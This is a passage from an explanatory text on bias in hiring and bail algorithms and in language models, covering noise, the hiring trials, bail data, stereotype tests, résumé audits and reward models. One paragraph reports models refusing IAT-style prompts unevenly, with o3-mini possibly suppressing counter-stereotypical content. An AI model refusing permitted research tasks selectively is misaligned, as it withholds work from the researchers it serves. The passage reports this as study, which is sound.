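Cowgill concludes that a little noise is enough to correct a bias that causes large losses, while correcting a small one takes more. Whether that is right depends on what makes the bias large. If the random push follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation $s$ has to satisfy

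$$s > \frac{b - r(p_1 - p_0)}{z}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$. (The formula applies when the prejudice is strong enough to outweigh the reward for picking the better applicant.) With the reward set to 1, some examples are:

| Pass rate, little-known college | Pass rate, famous university | Prejudice $b$ | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
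| 60% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 2.37 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.24 |

A wider gap in ability reduces the noise needed, because each accidental interview is more likely to reveal a good applicant. If ability stays the same, a more prejudiced recruiter requires more noise. Cowgill's wording sometimes suggests that a more prejudiced recruiter requires less, but the paper's proof doesn't support this.

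Even when the model makes the right choice, its predictions understate how good the disfavoured applicants are. If the recruiter picks them 45% of the time, the model learns pass rates of 27% and 22%, a ratio of 1.2, when the true ratio is 1.5. The ratio is correct only if the recruiter picks each type half the time, which amounts to choosing at random. This error can change the model's choice when applicants differ in other ways. Suppose some applicants from the famous university have relevant experience and would pass 50% of the time, and the recruiter picks them 55% of the time. Their recorded pass rate is 27.5%, so the model prefers them to the disfavoured applicants, who would pass 60% of the time but have a recorded rate of 27%.

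Much of the need for noise comes from the choice of label. If the company trained the model only on people who were interviewed, even a little noise in the recruiter's choices would let the model learn the true rates of 60% and 40%, given enough records. A recruiter who picked the little-known college in 1% of 10,000 choices would produce 100 interviews, enough to estimate the 60% with a standard error of about 5 points. This works because the weather is unrelated to an applicant's ability. If the recruiter instead made exceptions for people who were better than their records suggested, the estimate would be too high, which is how bias reversal arises.

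Noise in selection can't make up for prejudice in the interviews. If interviewers wrongly fail more than a third of the applicants from the little-known college who deserve to pass, the college's recorded pass rate falls below 40% even in a random sample. The model then picks the famous university, however erratic the recruiter was.

Experts may leave worse training data than novices if experience has made them more consistent but no less prejudiced. A model's agreement with past decisions is also a poor guide to its value. In the example, the model agrees with the perfectly consistent recruiter every time, so it does not improve on those decisions. It learns to do better from the records of the 45% recruiter, although it agrees with that recruiter in only 45% of cases.

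### A trial with software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested a model at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, using education, work experience, skills and the wording of the résumé to predict who would get an offer. The training data counted everyone without an offer as a failure, as in the theory.

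The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that around 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random draw guaranteed half of these applicants an interview, overriding the human screeners where necessary. The other half went through the usual screening. Interviewers and applicants didn't know about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as if a human had chosen everyone.

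The screeners interviewed about 50% of the model's picks without any intervention. The guarantee added another 30 percentage points, and most of the rest had withdrawn. These extra people, whom the model liked and the screeners would have rejected, are the interesting ones. Nobody can identify them individually, but their pass rate follows from comparing the two halves:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{offers with the guarantee} - \text{offers without it}}{\text{interviews with the guarantee} - \text{interviews without it}}$$

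The result was 37%, which implies that the guarantee produced about 11 more offers per 100 applicants. The extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than people whom both the model and the screeners selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer (about 15% in the draft's results section) and 12% less likely to show evidence of a competing offer. Those who took the job wrote and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day.

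Cowgill reports that the model increased hiring of non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous experience. The gains in quality also came from these candidates, especially those whom screeners had usually rejected but treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, the 2020 draft gives no figures for the separate groups and its section on the role of noise is empty, so this evidence is much weaker than the interview results.

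The experiment also only added interviews, so it shows that the company gained by interviewing the model's picks as well as its own. If the model had replaced the screeners, some applicants whom only the screeners liked would not have been interviewed, and the trial can't directly show how many of them would have come from each group.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

When a company hands selection to a consistent model, it also ends the accidental variation in human decisions that the model learned from. The company can replace that variation with deliberate experiments. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares two ways of choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, using records of 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. The company rejected about 95% of applicants on their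 résumés alone and hired roughly one in ten of those it interviewed.

The standard model predicted each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and selected those with the highest predictions. The alternative used an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{p}(x) + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

Here $\hat{p}(x)$ is the predicted chance of a hire for someone with features $x$, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the features, and $V$ is a measure of how much the features vary, summed over everyone in the training data. The bonus is large for people who differ from the average in ways that few past interviewees did. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's true chance of being hired.

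With a single yes-or-no feature, the square root becomes $\sqrt{(1-s)/m}$ for people who have the feature, where $m$ is their number in the training data and $s$ is their share of it. Suppose 100 of 2,000 past interviewees studied abroad. The bonus is then 19 percentage points for applicants who studied abroad and 1 point for the others. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a hire for the first group and 20% for the second, their scores are 29% and 21%, and the company interviews people who studied abroad. After 900 more of these interviews, their bonus is down to 5 points and the other group's is 3. If the company still hires only 10% of those who studied abroad, the scores are 15% and 23%, and the model goes back to choosing the others. If the company hires 30% of them instead, the model keeps choosing people who studied abroad, whom it would have passed over without the bonus.

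Both models started from the 2016–17 records and then selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed in each month from January 2018. The results were:

| Selected by | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants, so they were under-represented without the bonus and well over-represented with it. The bonus depended on all of an applicant's features together, not on race alone, and was on average only slightly larger for Black and Hispanic applicants. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

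They also tested the standard model with quotas that matched the applicant pool. The estimated hiring yield fell to about 10%. Applications arrived continuously, so the quotas sometimes forced the company to pick from a weak batch and sometimes stopped it from taking several strong candidates at once.

### Estimating how rejected applicants would have done

The 27% and 32% are estimates, because many of the people the models picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways. One was to look only at people the company had interviewed and compare each model with a third that predicted the recruiters' choices. When each model picked its top half, the company had hired 17% of the people only the standard model picked and 7% of those only the recruiter model picked. The same comparison for the model with the bonus gave 17% and 6%.

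They then used a form of importance weighting to estimate results for everyone the models selected:

$$\text{estimated yield} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{y_i}{e(x_i)}$$

$N$ is the number of people the model selected, and the sum covers those who were interviewed. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a hire and 0 otherwise, and $e(x_i)$ is the estimated chance that recruiters would interview someone with those features. If they interview 5% of such applicants, each interviewee counts as 20 people. The estimate is right on average only if the people interviewed resemble those with the same features who weren't. That is fairly plausible here, since the recruiters never met applicants and worked from much the same information as the model, though they did see a few more details, such as the exact university.

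Finally, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot good applicants in ways the data didn't capture, the applicants whom strict recruiters chose to interview should have done better, but they didn't. The researchers also used the differences in strictness to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Whichever model scored them, the company hired about 8.5% of those with above-median scores and about 6% of those with below-median scores.

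These borderline results are much less impressive than a yield three times the recruiters', and each difference in hiring is only about as large as its standard error. They don't contradict the main estimates, which concern the models' top few per cent of applicants rather than everyone in the top half, but they mean that the most striking numbers depend on the weighting. In the clearest borderline result, 4.5% of those whom the standard model scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those it scored low.

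The exercise was also a simulation on old records, so the models could learn only from picks whom the recruiters had interviewed. The model with the bonus therefore never got most of the information the bonus was meant to gather. Over 16 months, that model's share of Black and Hispanic picks showed no downward trend, and neither model visibly improved. In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues made Black applicants steadily more likely to succeed. The model with the bonus detected this much sooner than the standard one, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had little data on their success.

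### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal version 2018) compared a model with judges, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York judges are supposed to base bail decisions on whether the defendant will come back to court, so the researchers trained the model to predict missed court dates among the people judges had released. They didn't give the model data on race or ethnicity.

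The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. To check whether judges were simply reluctant to jail anyone, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges, whose cases were assigned nearly at random. A stricter judge who ranked defendants by risk would first jail the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and all of these extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

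The researchers then simulated a policy in which judges followed the model's ranking in every case. At the judges' own release rate of 73.6%, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of about 42%, with the same number of missed dates.

They assumed that defendants whom the model would release but judges had jailed would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges had released. They also tried the harshest possible assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates was then about 14%, and the reduction in jailing about 19%. Much of the benefit remains because it comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, whose behaviour is on record.

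At the judges' release rate, members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 90.1% of the defendants the model would jail, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. The main version therefore left the racial make-up of the jail population almost unchanged, with slightly more Black and slightly fewer Hispanic defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues report that a suitably designed version could reduce crime, jailing and racial disparities together. The number of minority defendants in jail can also fall while their share rises. If jailing fell by 42%, that number would fall by about a third even if every remaining detainee belonged to a minority.

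Noise probably contributed to these results. A model that copied the judges' usual decisions did better than the judges themselves, just as Goldberg's formulas did better than the psychologists they copied, so the judges' departures from their own habits seem to have been mostly mistakes. Through those mistakes, judges released high-risk defendants, and the courts recorded what the defendants did next. Cowgill likewise points to the random assignment of cases to judges as a source of the variation that the theory needs. Some judges may be more at fault than others. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

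### Why the results differ

In Cowgill's trial, an ordinary model brought in more non-traditional candidates, while in Li and colleagues' study an ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The way each model's training data treated applicants without interviews doesn't explain this difference in any simple way. Li and colleagues trained only on applicants who had interviews. They avoided counting the rest as failures because Rambachan and Roth had shown that doing so tends to produce more bias against minorities. Cowgill's company did count the rest as failures, yet its model apparently helped minorities.

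Bias reversal requires a decision-maker with useful private information. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' data don't seem to have had any, since strict recruiters chose no better than lenient ones. There was therefore little reason to expect the label to favour groups that recruiters had held to a higher standard.

The later stages of hiring probably mattered more. Black and Hispanic people made up between 9% and 10% of interviewees at Li and colleagues' company in 2018–19 but under 5% of its hires over the whole period, so they were apparently about half as likely as the average interviewee to be hired. A model that predicts hires will tend to rank them lower, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues suspect that the recruiters were trying to interview a diverse set of candidates but picked weaker candidates over stronger ones within the same demographic group. If so, a standard model that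 ignored diversity was bound to reduce it. At Cowgill's company, by contrast, the human screeners seem to have placed too much weight on factors such as elite colleges and referrals, so the model could find good candidates they had missed.

The two studies also measured different changes. Cowgill's model added interviews, while Li and colleagues' models had to choose the same number of people as the recruiters, so every extra place for one group meant one fewer for another. "Non-traditional" also covers many kinds of people. Li and colleagues' standard model reduced Black and Hispanic representation but selected more women than the recruiters did, so whether it was fairer than the recruiters depends on the group being compared.

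### Is "passed the interview" a biased label?

Both hiring studies count a candidate as good if the company's own interviewers approved. Interviewers can be prejudiced. Cowgill didn't tell them who had chosen each candidate, but they could still notice the candidate's sex, race or accent. If interviewers mark some group down, the model learns to do the same, and a test based on their verdicts won't reveal it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they measure whether a model improves the company's decisions by the company's own standards.

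Accepting an offer is also an ambiguous sign of quality. Cowgill's extra candidates had fewer competing offers, perhaps because other employers had overlooked them. That is good for the company, but a model trained on completed hires will partly learn who has few alternatives. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their models on offers instead of hires. The Black and Hispanic share was below 2% with the standard model and about 15% with the uncertainty bonus.

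Measures of later performance offer a partial check. The number of lines of code a programmer writes depends less on opinion than an interview does, although a good programmer may write fewer. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 employees. Those whom recruiters were more likely to select received top ratings less often, whereas the models' scores had a weak positive relationship with ratings. But ratings are also a manager's judgement, and performance measures cover only people who passed the interview, so they can't show whether rejected applicants would have done well.

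Bail data has an advantage because a court can record whether a defendant appeared without judging the person's character. Missed court dates are therefore a more trustworthy label than new arrests.

### Compared with whom?

For a company or court deciding whether to adopt a model, comparing it with the people who would otherwise decide is more useful than checking whether it treats groups equally, as critics often do. Suppose human screeners select 5% of inexperienced applicants and 25% of experienced ones for interview, while a model would select 12% and 23%. The model still favours experienced applicants, but it more than doubles an inexperienced applicant's chance of an interview.

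A model's weights can be misleading about the effect of using it. Cowgill reports that in the trial the weights often had the opposite sign to that effect. The model penalised some characteristics but helped the people who had them, because the screeners penalised those characteristics more. Similarly, Arnold and colleagues' finding of racial discrimination by a bail model doesn't settle whether adopting the model would increase discrimination, since that depends on how much the judges themselves discriminate.

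Being less biased than humans is a low standard, and it doesn't make a model's remaining bias acceptable. The comparison can also change as a technology spreads. An applicant rejected by one erratic recruiter may succeed with the next, but a consistent model will reject the same person every time. Li and colleagues add that the benefits of seeking out overlooked candidates may shrink if every company competes for them.

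In practice, models often advise human decision-makers rather than replace them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, point out that people frequently override algorithms, and that these overrides could either add useful information the algorithm lacks or bring back human bias. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation assumes that judges never override the model, so the real effect could be smaller, or larger if the judges' overrides were good. In Cowgill's trial, screeners who didn't know the model's opinion approved 60% of its picks, excluding people who had withdrawn. Screeners who knew that the model had recommended the candidate approved 85%. The screeners' own ratings of these candidates helped predict who would pass the interviews, but added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the model's score.

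## Language models: stereotypes learned from text

The hiring models described so far learned from the records of the company that used them. A recruiter can also give two résumés to a general-purpose language model that was not trained on those records and ask whom to interview. If the model favours one group, the preference may come from the text it first learned from, later training by its developer, or earlier turns in the same conversation.

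### The next word as a label

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage it gives a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually comes next. (In practice models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) This is supervised learning without a labeller, since the text itself supplies the answers.

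Suppose the training text has many sentences that begin "The nurse picked up the phone because", and the next word is "she" in 80% of them and "he" in the rest. If the model gives "she" a probability of $p$ and "he" a probability of $1-p$, its average loss on these sentences is $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p$ is 0.8. The model learns the link between nursing and women the same way it learns grammar, by minimizing this kind of loss.

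The 80% is a share of sentences, though, not of nurses. Writers point out what they find unusual ("a male nurse"), repeat clichés and write about some people far more than others, so frequencies in text can differ from those in the world even if no writer is prejudiced. A program that always chose the most likely word would also amplify the imbalance by writing "she" every time, just as a 55% tendency became 100%.

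There is experimental evidence that models pick up the slant of the particular text they are trained on. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that existing models, after further training on tweets by American partisans, took on the biases in those tweets.

### Measuring associations between words

The usual way to measure such associations comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words or faces by pressing one of two keys. In one round, for instance, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant ones, and in another round the pairing is switched. People tend to respond faster when the pairing matches a common stereotype. Psychologists disagree about what this measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that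 the test reflects regularities in a person's surroundings more than deep-seated prejudice. If so, a model trained on text from those surroundings should show similar associations.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan tested this in 2017 with word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are. Take a set $A$ of career words and a set $B$ of family words. The association of a name $w$ with careers rather than families is

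$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(w, b)$$

The test then compares a set $X$ of men's names with a set $Y$ of women's names:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

If men's names have an average association of 0.06, women's names have an average of −0.06, and the standard deviation over all the names is 0.08, then $d$ is 1.5. A $d$ of 0 would mean no difference, and the largest possible value is 2.

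Caliskan and colleagues tested word embeddings for ten associations from earlier psychological studies, most of which had used the IAT. Some were harmless, such as associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Others linked men with careers and science, or European American names with pleasant words. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) reports that the embeddings showed associations in the same direction as people's in every case.

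### Whose text it is

Most leading models learn partly from large public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. English is the main language of somewhat under half of those pages, although fewer than one person in five speaks it. The English share can be even higher in a model's training data, and was about 93% of the words for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It is harder to tell which countries the writers are from, since a page in English may come from Ohio, Lagos or Delhi.

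Researchers have tested for the effect by giving models questions from international surveys. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared a GPT model's answers with World Values Survey responses from 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of about −0.7. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, with survey data and found that all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer like someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey data for 71 to 81% of countries. These models had evidently learned something about other cultures that didn't show in their default answers.

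These comparisons can't separate the effect of the web text from the effect of later training. But collecting more pages in the same way wouldn't make their authors more representative, as with Meng's self-selected surveys.

### Models that pass explicit tests

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further on example answers and on human ratings of its own answers, a stage called post-training. One aim is to stop it from producing openly prejudiced statements, and by simple tests this works. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotyped guess but didn't contain enough information to answer. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

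They then adapted the IAT so that it needed no access to a model's embeddings, which companies often keep private. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. If $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that the model gives to label $s$, the bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

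In one example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. In another, it assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Part of the second result may have little to do with race, since English also uses "black" to describe moods, magic and humour. The bias was smaller when the labels were African names.

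Bai and colleagues used more than 33,000 prompts to test eight models released by early 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open Llama family. On average, the models showed a significant stereotyped association for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The larger models tended to show more bias.

The researchers also tested for bias in decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who would run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It said yes to women studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. When two people must be assigned to two different roles, there is no neutral answer, so even a slight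 bias can decide the outcome every time.

Stronger word associations went with more biased decisions. Moving from 0 to 1 on the word-association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may partly have been staying consistent with the word list it had just written. The decisions also closely mirrored the word tests, which makes a link easier to find than in ordinary use.

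More recently, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found biased associations in all ten models it tested. The associations were strongest for race and socioeconomic status, and they predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

### How long a model reasons

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in those steps roughly measures how much computation a task takes. Lee and Lai used this count in place of reaction time. In one test, they told a model to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, and then asked it to categorise "Steve". In the other condition, they reversed the instruction. They ran ten such tests, based on the ones from 2017, with 12,920 prompts per model.

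Four of the five models Lee and Lai tested (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) usually wrote more when the instruction went against the stereotype. The difference was greatest for o3-mini, which used 53% more tokens on average. Its effects ranged from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations in nine of the ten tests, while DeepSeek-R1's ranged from 0.12 to 0.72 in eight of them.

All five models also used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words. Models therefore seem to need extra reasoning for any unexpected instruction, and the race and gender results show which pairings are unexpected for a model. This fits the idea that the model has learned regularities from text. The results don't show that the model would treat Steve unfairly, because the instructions had already specified the right answer.

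The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed by using more tokens for the stereotyped pairings in the race and gender tests, including about 67 more in the career test. It often reasoned about whether the task was about bias, and it mentioned the IAT by name more than 1,600 times. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause, though they couldn't confirm this.

Refusals also differed between models, and nearly all came in the race tests. Claude refused 21% of all prompts, mostly the stereotyped ones. The o3-mini model refused only 6%, but 85% of those refusals came in the condition that went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai worry that o3-mini suppresses counter-stereotypical content. In the race tests, however, that condition asked the model to call white people's names unpleasant, which is also demeaning. It is more telling that o3-mini refused this request much more often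 than the same request about Black people's names.

It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model's answers less biased. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that such reasoning reduces implicit social bias only selectively. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction across the ten models they tested.

### Résumé audits that disagree

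Researchers test language models for hiring bias by changing the name or another sign of group membership on a résumé and leaving the rest alone. Studies differ on which groups the models favour. This is not what we would expect if the models simply copied the prejudices in their training text, because they should then treat job applicants much as employers have.

*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes a University of Washington audit with over 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and nine occupations. The audit tested three language models of the kind used in recruitment software, not chatbots. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans, and only the first name varied. The models favoured white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests. They also favoured men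 for human resources jobs, where about three-quarters of workers are women, so the bias did not simply reflect who usually does each job.

Other audits have found mixed patterns. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the models it tested favoured women but marked down Black men. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used profiles from a European freelance marketplace and found little discrimination against minorities on average, but the same qualifications carried different weight for different groups.

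The largest of these studies got nearly the opposite result from the Washington audit. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 American occupations. Each model chose between two applicants 70,800 times, and each résumé stated the applicant's sex, race and whether they had a disability. The table compares the 20 models that had been through post-training with earlier experiments on human employers:

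| Applicants compared | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black, relative to white | −32% | +9% |
| Women, relative to men | +4% | +13% |
| Disabled, relative to non-disabled | −41% | −6% |

The models' preferences are modest. With a 13% advantage, a woman would win about 53 of every 100 contests against equally qualified men. The comparison with employers is inexact because experiments on racial discrimination usually signal race through names instead of stating it.

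The result for Black applicants resembles bias reversal, but it does not show the kind that Rambachan and Roth described. In their kind, models trained on more prejudiced text would favour Black applicants more, and no one varied the training text to test this.

### Post-training or test design?

Post-training is one possible reason for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training, and found that it raised the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the starting effects were tiny. By their figures, a woman's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified man rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%.

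Before post-training, the models also gave very little weight to qualifications. Post-training raised those weights by 235 to 352%. If it had only made the models' choices less random, every weight would have grown in the same proportion. Instead, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew somewhat more than the weights on qualifications, and the disability penalty grew less. Much of the "amplification" may therefore come from models using the whole résumé more consistently, with a smaller added preference for women and Black applicants.

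Wang and colleagues looked for the source of that push in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish all of it. In the safety part of the post-training data, examples that advocate equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. Disabled applicants also fared worst in the hiring tests, but this could be a coincidence, because post-training helped women more than Black applicants even though race had more of these examples than gender.

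*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten models before and after post-training, using names to signal applicants' race and sex and graduation dates to signal age. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten. In Olmo 3, it arose when the developers trained the model on example answers, the same stage that most improved its choice of well-qualified applicants. But a 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that the original training text influenced a model's biases more than post-training did.

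Test design probably explains some of the disagreement too. A résumé that states an applicant's race may lead a model to apply its post-training on discrimination, whereas a first name is a subtler clue that can also suggest age or social class. The tasks also differed, since GPT-4 gave the white candidate the better job when assigning two people to two jobs, not when choosing one person for one vacancy. The Washington models were of a different type and presumably had not had a chatbot's post-training. Researchers would have to run the same models through all of these designs to measure each factor's effect.

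Besides the direction of the bias, another concern is that different employers' models may reject the same applicants. Suppose people apply to ten employers that each reject half their applicants. If the employers decide independently, about one applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same model, half will. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made different companies' models agree more, largely because they all became better at judging qualifications. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

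A human reviewer may not catch the bias. In a second Washington study, which Norton also describes, 528 people screened résumés. Without AI recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a biased AI recommended candidates, they followed its racial preference up to 90% of the time.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

These audits all concern real groups, and the training text contains many opinions about them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that influence by inventing four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game psychologists had already run with people.

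The player advises the mayor of a fictional town on 40 job openings. One applicant from each group applies for each opening. The player picks one, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

To measure how far a player funnels groups into particular jobs, Wu and colleagues calculated a stratification index. If a share $p_{gj}$ of the hires from group $g$ goes to job class $j$, the index for one game is

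$$\text{SI} = 2 - \underset{g}{\text{mean}}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}\right)$$

A group spread evenly over the four classes contributes 0, a group split between two classes contributes 1, and a group confined to one class contributes 2. The averages over many games were:

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 |
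| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than older ones from the same family, although newer models usually do better on ordinary bias tests. When the models answered directly, the index for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than eight times that for Claude 3 Haiku. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that o3 was still the most extreme of the 15 models in the study's 2026 version. All the models named here date from 2025 or earlier, so the latest models may behave differently.

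The bias comes from too little exploration. Suppose the first doctor a model hires is a Tufa. The hire will probably succeed, so the model picks a Tufa for the next medical job too, and gets no evidence that a Weki would have done as well. An early failure can likewise lead the model to avoid a group. Predictive policing has a similar problem when officers return to the streets where they have already found crime.

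Any strategy in this game earns an average of 36 points out of 40, so the player loses nothing by repeating a success. A model told only to maximise points has no reason to spread the jobs across groups. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, early failures led the models to try other groups, and they stratified less.

To check that the models were not already biased about the made-up names, the researchers gave them single vacancies with no history and pooled 400 choices. The index was between 0.03 and 0.23, below the 0.25 for random choice. That comparison is too lenient because chance differences shrink as choices accumulate. With 400 random choices spread evenly over the groups, the index would be only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 with direct answers had the highest index, 0.23, and also repeated its assignments from one game to the next more than the other models did.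 It may have started with a slight bias, perhaps because of how the names sound or their order. Most of the other models formed different stereotypes in different games, with about as much variation as people show, which is good evidence that the stereotypes arose during play.

Of the remedies Wu and colleagues tried, step-by-step reasoning and more random outputs made little difference, and telling the models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety worked much better. The models received an extra point for the first hire from a group in a given class of jobs, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Nearly all of them then spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random choice would. Like the uncertainty bonus in Li and colleagues' hiring study, this bonus rewards the model for choosing people it would otherwise pass over. But it would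 reduce the number of successful hires if groups really did differ in which jobs suited them.

More information about each applicant also helped. In a version about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Similarly, in the Washington audit, which used real names, cutting the résumés down to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22%. School-leavers and people returning to work after years of caring for relatives have the least to put on a résumé, so they are probably the most exposed to both kinds of bias.

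## Human ratings as labels for language models

Web text comes without labels, but post-training uses labels from human raters. Developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The raters are only a sample of the people who will use the model, and some of their choices are mistakes. A model can therefore go wrong because its raters were unrepresentative, because they made mistakes, or both.

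### From choices to a reward model

Training a language model involves far more answers than people could judge. The developer therefore uses the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into the chance that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

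Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

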